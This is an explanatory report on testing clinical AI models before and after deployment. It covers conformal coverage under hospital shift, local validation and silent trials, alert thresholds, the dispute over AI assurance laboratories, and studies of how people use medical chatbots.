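Many different models can usually fit the same training data equally well, some by using signs of the disease and others by using shortcuts. This is called underspecification. Whether training produces one kind or the other may depend partly on luck, and a test on similar data can't distinguish them because they all get the same score.

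Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, gives an example from supply chains rather than health care. For each of eight prediction tasks, Lee trained 50 models that differed only in the random numbers used during training, then applied conformal prediction so that each model's list of possible answers would contain the right one 90% of the time. In one task, the models predicted where an item would ship from. Their lists contained the right answer 91% of the time on data from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, but only 73% of the time on average on later data. Lee's confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation between models rose from less than one percentage point to about 36. Some models must have kept nearly all of their coverage while others lost most of it, and the earlier results gave no way to choose between them.

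### How far a guarantee can fall

Not every guarantee is at risk. A mathematical proof, such as the one for the opioid dose cap, holds for any mix of patients.

Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, and a move to another hospital usually breaks it. How much coverage they can lose has a limit, though, which depends on the total-variation distance between the old and new scores. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Lee cites a result by Barber and colleagues that bounds the loss by this distance:

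$$\text{coverage at the new hospital} \ge 1 - \alpha - \text{TV}$$

A list contains the right diagnosis when that diagnosis has a score below the threshold. The probability of this event can't change from one hospital to another by more than the total variation distance (TV) between their data distributions.

Suppose that the correct diagnosis gets a low score for 70% of the old hospital's patients, a medium score for 20% and a high score for 10%. The threshold lies between medium and high, so coverage is 90%. At the new hospital, the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

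$$\text{TV} = \frac{|0.7-0.5| + |0.2-0.2| + |0.1-0.3|}{2} = 0.2$$

The lower bound on coverage is therefore 70%, and coverage here is exactly 70%. If the shift had produced more low scores instead, coverage would have risen.

The bound is disappointing as a practical guarantee because the new hospital has to know the correct diagnoses, and their scores, to calculate the distance. If it knows the diagnoses, it can measure coverage directly. Records without diagnoses show how much the patients' features have changed, but not whether the same features now go with a different disease.

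Coverage can fall far below its target when a model is used at another hospital. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five kidney disease models on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and set conformal thresholds for 90% coverage. On other patients from Vellore, coverage ranged from 80% to 98%, and all five models had an AUC of 1.00. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, coverage was between 20.6% and 24.7%, and the AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.58.

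This was a deliberately harsh test, which Eniolade calls a stress test and not an external validation. Kidney disease affected 62.5% of the Vellore patients but 23.7% of those in Boston. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 inputs, and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from Vellore. No sensible hospital would use a model like this, but the test shows that a model can fail on unfamiliar patients without warning the doctor. One of the models gave every Boston patient a single definite answer, not a longer list, and was right for 23.7% of them. It would have got the same result by telling everyone that they had kidney disease.

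### Alarms that ring for everything

Lee's supply-chain study suggests that detecting a shift is of limited use to a hospital deciding when to worry about the guarantee. Three standard detectors found a shift in all eight tasks, but coverage fell by 0.1 points in one task and by 77.1 in another. The strength of the detectors' signals was almost unrelated to the size of the fall.

The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors. With tens of thousands of records or more in each task, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, and for one detector Lee counted values above 0.002 as a shift when the usual cut-off is 0.1. But better settings would not solve the deeper problem, which is that these detectors measure whether the data have changed, while coverage depends on whether the model relied on the part that changed. The worst failures came from models that relied heavily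 on document numbers, which differ for every new order.

Lee proposes checking, before deployment, what share of a model's total reliance on its inputs falls on a single input. Across 16 tasks, this share correlated at 0.85 with the loss of coverage. The check worked best for boosted decision trees, which include Epic's revised model, and poorly for neural networks. None of the tasks was a medical diagnosis, and Lee describes the suggested cut-off of 40% as exploratory.

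### Errors that cancel out

Pooled results can hide poor performance at individual hospitals. If coverage is 80% at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%, which exactly meets a 90% target. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in records from intensive care units at 82 American hospitals.

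Their models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. Since hospitals differ in which tests they record, the researchers picked a measurement that some hospitals often leave out, and calibrated separately for patients with and without it. For three kinds of model, this moved the worse-off group's pooled coverage 0.3 to 1.9 points closer to 90%. When they assessed each hospital separately, the improvement shrank to under half a point for two of the models, and the result got slightly worse for the third. For the first two, most of the reduction in improvement came from errors that had cancelled out in the pooled figures.

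In the same study, one model's lists contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, almost exactly the 90% target, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a list that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method can miss most deaths and still be right for close to 90% of patients overall. You et al. raised the figure for deaths to 90.8% by calibrating for risk and outcome together, but then 63.7% of all patients got a list containing both "survives" and "dies".

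### Giving some cases more weight

If only the mix of patients has changed, a hospital can correct for it by reweighting the old calibration cases. Each case gets a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how common such patients are at the new hospital divided by how common they were at the old one:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The method then chooses the lowest threshold that covers 90% of the total weight instead of 90% of the cases. The total includes the new patient's weight. Suppose 20% of the old hospital's patients were over 70, compared with 50% at the new one. Each older patient in the calibration set then counts as 2.5 cases and each younger patient as 0.625. With the correct weights, the average guarantee holds again.

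The first drawback is that the hospital must know the density ratio. The ratio is easy to work out for two age groups, but for records with hundreds of measurements someone has to estimate it, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

The populations also have to overlap. If the old hospital treated no children, there are no cases to reweight, and the method can't work for a children's ward. A small overlap is nearly as bad, because a few patients then determine the threshold. Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, 1,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of 640. If only 2% of the old patients had been over 70, it would be about 78.

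Reweighting by age or test results can't correct for a change in how signs relate to disease. A similar method weights cases by diagnosis to correct for changes in disease frequency, but it assumes that sick patients look the same in both places. Neither method fits hospitals that differ in several ways at once, as the four in the Epic study did.

### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how the patients have changed. It treats the permitted error rate as a dial and turns it after each patient whose true diagnosis becomes known:

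$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\alpha_t$ is the current setting, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last list missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ controls how fast the setting changes. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers the setting by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later lists longer, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. These changes cancel out when one list in ten misses the right answer. If the setting starts at 10%, the average error rate after $T$ patients is within $(0.9 + \gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of the target for any sequence of patients. This bound is about 9 points after 1,000 patients and 0.9 points after 10,000.

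The method needs a steady supply of correct diagnoses. An emergency department may know within days who had sepsis, but a cancer screening programme can wait years to find out whom it missed. If a hospital investigates only the patients the model flags, it will never learn about most of the misses, and the method will adjust the model in the wrong direction.

The guarantee also holds only on average over time. A long period of overcautious lists can offset a month in which the lists miss half the cancers, but it doesn't help the patients seen that month.

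Even when a method recovers coverage, its lists of possible answers may be too long to be useful. In Lee's three worst tasks, the adaptive method raised coverage by 48 to 72 points but made the lists much longer. In a task with 459 possible answers, the lists contained between 74% and 89% of them. The lists were still short enough to be useful in only one of the three tasks.

### Starting again with local cases

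The most dependable repair is to replace the old calibration set with a new one collected at the hospital that will use the model. If the local cases represent the next patients, exchangeability holds again, whatever kind of shift there was. The hospital doesn't need to know a density ratio or even why the old threshold failed. The new set requires perhaps 1,000 cases for which somebody has established the right answer, and more if the hospital wants separate guarantees for subgroups.

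Recalibration makes a model's error rate predictable but does not improve the model. In Boston, 76% of Eniolade's patients had healthy kidneys. A model that can't tell these patients apart could answer "healthy" for everyone and be right 76% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it would have to answer "healthy or diseased" for at least 58% of them. The guarantee would then be valid, but the hospital could tell from how often the model gave both answers that it shouldn't buy it.

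A hospital can go further and retrain the model on its own records, but this takes far more data. Dutta and colleagues trained Epic's revised model for Mass General Brigham on about 250,000 visits, which the whole system could supply from five months of records. Its two smallest hospitals together had about 11,000 visits in the five and a half months of the study. A hospital with half that many would need roughly 20 years to collect 250,000, and by then its oldest records would no longer reflect its current patients and treatments.

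## How is a system tested in the place where it will be used?

Local validation means testing how well a model works on a hospital's own patients. It takes far fewer cases than retraining, so a hospital that could never train its own model can often still test one built elsewhere. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that it should replace external validation, in which researchers test a model on one or a few outside data sets and then treat it as safe in general.

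Researchers often test a model on whatever outside data they can get, whether or not it resembles data from the places that will buy the model. Many models also use operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care, so Youssef and colleagues question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output, which differs between teams. Because hospitals change, Youssef and colleagues want each one to test a model before deployment and at intervals afterward, as technology companies routinely do with their own models.

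The Epic study supports them, since four hospital systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) write in *ESR Essentials* that in studies submitted for regulatory approval, usually about half the patients have the disease, because a lower share would require a much larger study. In such a study, the alert that the two fictional hospitals bought would have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 90%, far higher than at either hospital. Klontzas and colleagues advise radiologists to test products locally even if they carry the CE mark required for sale in the European Union.

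It still seems too strong to say that external validation should be "replaced," because it gives buyers an easy way to rule out weak models. A model that has failed at four other hospitals probably isn't worth testing at a fifth.

### Defining the decision

A hospital has to decide what an alert is for before testing it. Suppose a sepsis alert pages the senior nurse on a ward, who then examines the patient and can order blood tests. The hospital then knows whose workload matters and when the sepsis score has to be ready.

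The hospital can list the data the model needs at the time of each prediction. The result of a blood sample taken at 06:00 may not appear on the ward's screens until 07:30, but a database may file it under 06:00. A test on past records that uses this result for a 06:30 prediction will make the model look better than it can be in practice. The hospital also needs to choose a definition of sepsis and list the equipment and software versions that supply the data.

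Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, want each hospital to name who owns the model locally, who reviews its performance and who can switch it off. They also suggest a minimum test for departments without data scientists. Staff would assemble a representative set of local cases, compare the model's output with radiologists' readings or a better reference, and check the results for each major scanner, imaging protocol and care setting.

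It makes sense to start with past cases, because a computer can process years of them in days. Obtaining the labels is usually the slowest step. Awais and Rehman suggest taking them from expert review, pathology results or follow-up scans, and allow hospitals to add extra cases of disease to the test set. The extra cases make sensitivity easier to measure, but the positive predictive value will be too high unless the hospital corrects it for the true prevalence.

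### Thresholds that staff can keep up with

The next step is to choose a threshold. If clinicians judge that missing one septic patient is as bad as 19 needless examinations, the alert should page the nurse whenever the expected harm of silence is greater. For a patient whose risk is $p$, this means

$$19p > 1-p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

A hospital where examinations take nurses away from sicker patients might choose a ratio of 9 to 1, which gives a threshold of 10%. The formula works only if the model's predicted risks match local rates. It also doesn't account for how many pages the nurses can answer. If a 5% threshold produces 40 pages a day and the nurses can answer only ten, the hospital must either hire more nurses or raise the threshold and miss more patients.

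*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening programme in San Francisco that started by considering its capacity. At the hospital, 92% of patients have public insurance or none. Women usually go home before a radiologist reads their mammograms, and have to come back for more imaging if the result is suspicious. The researchers wanted to offer immediate readings to the women at highest risk, using Mirai, a free model that estimates from a mammogram the risk of breast cancer within a year.

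The hospital did about 31 screening mammograms per working day and routinely fitted in up to two same-day follow-up examinations. The researchers ran the Mirai model on 114,229 of the hospital's mammograms from 2006 to 2023 and set the threshold to flag the top 10%, or about three women a day. From December 2024 to June 2025, the model flagged 525 of 4,145 women (12.7%), or about four a day.

Such forecasts can be badly wrong. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier programme elsewhere whose threshold was expected to flag 14% of women but flagged 29%. At that rate, the San Francisco programme would have flagged nine women a day. About a third of the women who received immediate readings needed more imaging, so the hospital would have had to do about three extra examinations a day, more than it usually fitted in.

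The archive predicted workload better than it predicted cancer rates. The researchers had expected about 60 cancers per 1,000 flagged women. They found 60 per 1,000 among the 100 women who joined the fast track, but only 32 per 1,000 (17 cancers) among all 525 flagged women. They followed some women for only three months, so later diagnoses might narrow the gap.

The model flagged 17 of the 25 women in whom screening found cancer, a sensitivity of 68% (95% confidence interval about 46% to 85%). This is acceptable for choosing who goes first, because radiologists still read the unflagged women's mammograms in the usual way. The same sensitivity could be disastrous if the model were used to send women home without further attention.

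### Running the model in silence

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases while the hospital hides the model's output from everyone giving care. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists problems that a silent trial can reveal but a test on archived data can't, such as inputs that arrive late or not at all, and too many alerts to handle.

*The silent trial* describes a model meant to identify infants whose swollen kidneys had a blockage. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the silent-trial data differed from the development data in the infants' ages, the ratio of left to right kidneys among the blocked ones, and the format of the images. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further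 sets of silent cases.

Youssef and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent phase. A hospital that does this can't use the same cases to show that the new version works, so it has to run the silent trial again with new cases.

Most declines are smaller. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. During a three-month silent run, the system performed somewhat worse than it had on past notes, and its grades for side effects matched those of human reviewers on 62% of notes. It made 31,824 judgements on 884 notes. Judgements about the same note tend to be right or wrong together, so the number of notes is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

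A longer run can show whether performance changes over time. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at a London children's hospital silently predicted how long 1,052 patients would stay and measured performance separately for each of six months. With about 175 admissions a month, small changes could easily be due to chance.

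The hospital should fix the model's threshold and the pass mark before the silent run starts, or it will be tempted to adjust both to suit the results. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) locked its thresholds after testing on past cases and then ran the model silently on consecutive new ones. During surgery, the model ruled out cancer in 70.1% of assessments, with a negative predictive value (NPV) of 97.3%. About one in 37 of the cases it cleared was therefore malignant, a result the paper describes as safe. A hospital that had set a minimum NPV of 99% would have rejected the model.

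UCLA's *Same-Day Diagnostic Imaging in Breast Cancer Screening* requires a model to do no worse than radiologists on the institution's own screening patients before it moves to a pilot, then to wider use. "No worse" needs a numerical margin, since a margin of one missed cancer in 100 is much harder to meet than a margin of ten.

The hospital should also decide in advance when to stop a silent trial. It might agree to end the trial if a fifth of scores arrive too late to act on, or if the model misses more patients than the pass mark allows. It should also decide whether anyone may alert clinicians during the trial when the model seems to have found something urgent. In San Francisco, the model also ran on days when the hospital offered no fast track, and nobody told radiologists or patients about its flags. Ten of the women it flagged on those days had cancer, and they waited a median of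 74 days for a biopsy, while the six women with cancer in the fast track waited about six days. The ten received the hospital's normal care, but their wait shows why a silent trial shouldn't last longer than needed to collect the evidence.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to run silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a team that reviewed silent trials from around the world reports huge variation in methods and measures. Some trials used metrics that weren't clinically useful, and others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The team found no formal guidelines and would like silent trials to become mandatory. Several of its members belong to the CANAIRI collaboration, which is writing guidance. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues,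 2025) sets out the collaboration's case for local evaluation.

The published evidence is also thin. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for research on clinical AI after development and included only 18 studies, among them silent trials, monitoring studies and work on governance. The evidence from live use came mostly from rich countries and disproportionately from radiology. They did not search hospitals' internal reports, where many silent trials are probably recorded.

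### Ten weeks at one hospital

Suppose a hospital sees 300 eligible patients a week and 2% of them, or six, have sepsis. If the alert misses nobody, the hospital needs 59 septic patients to rule out a miss rate of 5%, which takes just under ten weeks on average. Because cases arrive irregularly, the hospital should plan for 12 weeks if it wants a 95% chance of reaching 59.

The alert will probably miss someone. If the hospital wants only hospital A's guarantee, that the alert catches at least 85% of septic patients, it can allow up to four misses among the 59. An alert that misses 15% of septic patients would pass this test less than 5% of the time. One that misses 5% would pass about 83% of the time, but one that misses 10%, which also meets the guarantee, would pass only 28% of the time. The hospital might want a longer trial to reduce the chance of rejecting a good alert.

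False alarms are much easier to measure. Ten weeks provide about 2,890 patients without sepsis. If the alert flags 289 of them, the false-alarm rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of only about 9% to 11%. If it also catches all 59 septic patients, the hospital can make some claims with confidence and others not at all:

| Claim | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| The alert misses fewer than 5% of septic patients on these wards | Yes, with 95% confidence, if later patients are similar |
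| Staff will receive about 35 alerts a week, one in six correct | Yes, if patients and equipment stay much the same |
| The alert misses fewer than 5% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients | No. About six of them had sepsis, so the miss rate could be 39% |
| The alert will work as well in winter | No, if the trial ran in spring |
| Patients will do better | No, because nobody acted on the alerts |

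The hospital would have to run the trial for nearly two years to test that smaller group properly. Testing the last claim requires a trial in which staff see the alerts. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes a similar point about laboratories, where silent running can reveal delays and technical failures but can't establish that the software saves pathologists time or changes their decisions. Youssef and colleagues say local validation can assess differences in how staff respond, but only rounds of validation after the alert goes live can do this.

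Labeling also takes a lot of time, because someone has to check whether each of the 2,600 or so patients without an alert had sepsis. At ten minutes per record, this would take more than 400 hours. Checking a random tenth of the records would take about 43 hours, but if the alert had missed four patients with sepsis, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the sample included none of them.

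### Alerts that come after the doctor

A model could pass this trial and still be useless as an early warning. Yang, Jiao and colleagues warn in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) that a model may be detecting clinicians' own suspicion. A nurse who is worried about a patient measures blood pressure more often, and a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test. Both actions leave traces in the record. The model correctly raises its score in response, but the staff already know about the problem. An alert would help most when nobody has noticed the problem, but then these traces are missing.

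The oral vancomycin and antibiotic examples were obvious cases of this, but Yang and colleagues argue that the usual checks miss subtler ones. Data leakage normally means that the model was given information from the future during evaluation. A lactate order placed an hour before the prediction is not from the future, so the evaluation passes the leakage check. External validation doesn't help either if doctors at the other hospital also order lactate tests when they are worried.

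Staff members' actions contain plenty of information. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record.

A sepsis alert can score much worse when it is tested only on predictions made before doctors start planning treatment. In one study, the early Epic model had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47 when researchers also left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. But the revised Epic model's AUCs barely changed, staying between 0.80 and 0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. These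 results are a reason to test each model for this fault rather than assume they all have it.

In these comparisons, leaving out later predictions changes which patients remain and how many of them have sepsis, so the drop does not measure how much a model depends on clinicians' judgement. An order is also an imperfect stand-in for suspicion, because a doctor may have been worried for hours before placing it, and some hospitals order lactate routinely. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several stand-ins, such as the first note that mentions infection, the first test and the first treatment.

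A silent trial is a good setting for testing whether a model's alerts come before staff act, because staff don't see the alerts and so can't be prompted by them. The hospital records when each alert would have appeared and when staff first acted. If the model flags all 59 septic patients but staff had already ordered cultures for 35 of them, its sensitivity is 100% but it gives early warning for only 24 patients, or 41%. The hospital might still use such a model to rank patients already under investigation, but it should not present the alerts to nurses as early warnings.

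Developers can't stop a model from relying on staff's suspicions just by removing orders from its inputs, because suspicion also affects how often staff take measurements. Before anyone claims that a model recognises deterioration earlier than staff do, Yang and colleagues want evidence that doesn't depend on what staff did. In their example, reviewers look at a patient's record as it stood at 06:00 on the third day after pancreatic surgery and, without knowing what happened later, judge whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery. Repeating this with the record as it stood at other times shows when the trouble first became recognisable, and the hospital can compare that time with the times of the alert and the first order. The reviews take a lot of senior doctors' time, so a hospital could limit them to a sample of patients. Yang and colleagues proposed this method but did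 not test it on any data.

### Testing on hard cases

Some dangerous cases are too rare to turn up in ten weeks, so the hospital has to find or make them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that, during the silent stage, researchers test the system on images that are severely distorted by metal implants or show anatomy unlike anything in the training data. It also recommends checking the system on different groups of patients.

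Which hard cases to test depends on where the system will be used. A clinic that follows up hip replacements will see metal in nearly every scan, while a children's hospital has more reason to test the system on scans of small bodies. A hospital considering a model that detects collapsed lungs could search its archive for X-rays taken before anyone inserted a chest drain, to check that the model doesn't rely on the drain to identify the condition.

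Synthetic cases give testers more control. A tester can copy a real record and change only one thing, such as deleting the lactate result or entering a weight in pounds as if it were kilograms, so any change in the score must come from that edit. Testers could also delete the culture order from the records of septic patients and see whether the score drops sharply. A sharp drop would suggest that the system relies on the doctor's suspicion of sepsis, but a steady score wouldn't rule this out, because the record may contain other signs of that suspicion.

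Stress tests can't measure how often a model will fail on a hospital's patients. If a model fails on ten of 50 synthetic cases, the 20% failure rate depends on which cases the tester chose. A model could also fail on a computer-drawn tumour because the drawing doesn't look like a real one. Stress tests are more useful for deciding when not to use a model. If a model misreads scans with metal in them, the hospital can send all such scans straight to a radiologist.

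### Hospitals that cannot test alone

The procedure is hard for small hospitals to carry out. One with 30 eligible patients a week instead of 300 would need nearly two years to see 59 septic patients, and might have nobody to review the records. It can still run Awais and Rehman's minimum test and learn whether the software works with its scanners and how many alerts it produces, but it can't establish a tight bound on missed cases from its own data.

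Buyers also depend on vendors. The San Francisco researchers could set any threshold because Mirai is open source. Awais and Rehman expect every hospital to be free to test a commercial product, but whether the hospital can change the threshold depends on the product. Retraining almost always requires the vendor's involvement and a regulator's review. A hospital that finds a fault may therefore be able to do little except restrict the product or stop using it. Hospitals would be wise to secure access to the raw scores before signing a contract.

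Another objection is that many local tests may not produce general knowledge. Suppose a model has a fault that affects one patient in 10,000. A hospital that tests it on 2,950 patients has about a 75% chance of seeing no cases. Fifty such hospitals would together see about 15 cases on average, but they would recognise the pattern only if they used the same version of the model, defined errors in the same way and shared their results. Given the variation that the Adelaide team found, this is unlikely without coordination. The American College of Radiology offers part of a solution through AI-LAB, which lets hospitals evaluate models on their own data, and Assess-AI, a registry that monitors how imaging models perform in real use.

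The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose backers include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health, proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to vet products before hospitals used them. Reader (2024) reported a critic's objection that AI needs to be tested in a variety of settings, not only in large academic centres, and fine-tuned wherever a hospital installs it. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that smaller firms should join the coalition if they wanted a say, and that CHAI would be a failure if only academic institutions and large technology companies led it.

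The critic had a good point, because a laboratory that tests a model on its own archive is performing another external validation. Michigan would not have learned from the laboratory's certificate that it needed a much lower threshold than the other systems did. The network could have met this need for small hospitals only by testing models on their data.

The political opposition was about power. Becker's Hospital Review's *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism* reports that four Republican members of Congress warned the Department of Health and Human Services in December 2024 that the laboratories could create conflicts of interest. Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* adds that they questioned the department's legal authority. After the change of administration, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, called CHAI a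 potential "cartel". In Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, he argues that no company should feel compelled to submit its work to competitors or "people that are entangled with their competitors". Anderson answered that the coalition's 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025).

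O'Neill and Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, wrote in the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. The worry about competitors judging one another is reasonable, but it supports having independent laboratories at least as much as it supports having none.

CHAI had certified two laboratories by the time of the dispute, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. It has since dropped the laboratory network, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports. DistilINFO describes the network's replacement as a list of vetted companies that sell tools for governing AI. In July 2026, CHAI launched a programme to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, according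 to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*.

Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that states are setting up sandboxes, supervised schemes for trying out medical AI, while federal regulation has stalled. Anderson, CHAI's CEO, told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work.

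## Does an accurate system lead to better decisions and healthier patients?

An alert that passes a silent trial may still not help patients. It helps only if someone notices it, believes it and does something they would not otherwise have done, and if the treatment works.

Suppose 1,000 patients at hospital A develop sepsis and the alert flags 850 of them, which meets the guarantee. Staff respond promptly to 70% of these alerts. Half of the patients they reach are already on antibiotics, and earlier treatment saves one in 25 of the others. The number of lives saved is

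$$1{,}000 \times 0.85 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.04 \approx 12$$

The guarantee covers only the sensitivity of 0.85. Raising sensitivity to 95% would save about one more life, while getting staff to respond to 90% of alerts would save about three more. These numbers are invented, but the tests described so far measure only sensitivity, and the other factors can be much smaller than developers expect.

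### When the public uses a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when ordinary people use a language model for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed where the right course of action fell on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

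The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person up to two scenarios to imagine as their own. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

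The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did about equally well at choosing an action, and both tended to underestimate the urgency of the situation. The choice of action would affect a real patient first, so the chatbots didn't help here and probably did little harm.

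Transcripts show where accuracy was lost. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but roughly half or more of the people who saw one left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly better, with 39% correct, so users evidently had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

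The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Two common substitutes for a study with people would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. Some models scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

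The study's data are from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three that it tested. A model that asks better follow-up questions might lose much less information, so the gap may be a different size for current chatbots. Participants were also reading about symptoms rather than feeling them, and the scoring favours anyone who lists many conditions. But the models' medical knowledge was already close to perfect on these scenarios, so improving it alone could not have closed the gap.

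### Where the 61 points went

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) breaks the fall from 95% to 34% into parts by dropping the benchmark's assumptions one at a time.

| What the researchers measured | Correct | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a complete scenario written by doctors | 95% | |
| The model answers a single message written by a member of the public | 83% | 12 |
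| The model and the user have a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The user gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

The total of 31 points is the same whichever assumption the researchers drop first, but the split between 12 and 19 changes. The last 30 points are the remainder, so they would include any error from the earlier steps. In Bean and colleagues' transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as users gave one, which supports the estimate.

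Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the first 31 points task assumptions. Developers can test these by collecting real messages and conversations and comparing them with the benchmark's. The last 30 points depend on an outcome assumption, that people will act on what the model suggests. No benchmark can test this, because a benchmark scores the text a model produces, not what a person does after reading it. Someone might eventually build a simulated user that behaves like real people, but they would have to study real people first and recheck the simulation whenever the interface or the type of user changed.

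The researchers propose that a benchmark's designers write a BenchmarkCard, a short document stating who wrote the questions, whether the questions contain all the necessary information, whether the test allows conversation, who makes the final decision and what outcome the benchmark measures. They also propose that a hospital mark which of these assumptions hold on its own wards. The card for the benchmark in the chatbot study would state that the model's answer is final, and a hospital whose patients make their own decisions would mark that assumption as false.

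In staged evaluation, the hospital begins with the closest benchmark and collects a small sample of real conversations to test the task assumptions. If the model's performance drops sharply, the developers improve it before going further. The hospital then ranks the outcome assumptions, looks for existing evidence on each, and runs a behavioural study or randomised trial for the most important assumptions that lack evidence. This order makes sense because the hospital can catch failures with inexpensive checks before anyone pays for a trial. The cards are less certain to help, because Raman and colleagues haven't tested whether they change anyone's decisions. A hospital could have learned from a card that the 95% might not carry over, but it couldn't have predicted the 34%.

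### Doctors and simulated cases

Some of the most impressive results in AI diagnosis come from simulations. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study published that month in *Science*. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

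This is a much more demanding test than an exam, because the system had to decide what to ask. It shows that the system can diagnose such cases better than these physicians. But the system worked alone, so the test didn't measure how well physicians would do with its help, or how patients would fare.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier trial with 50 physicians and six written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

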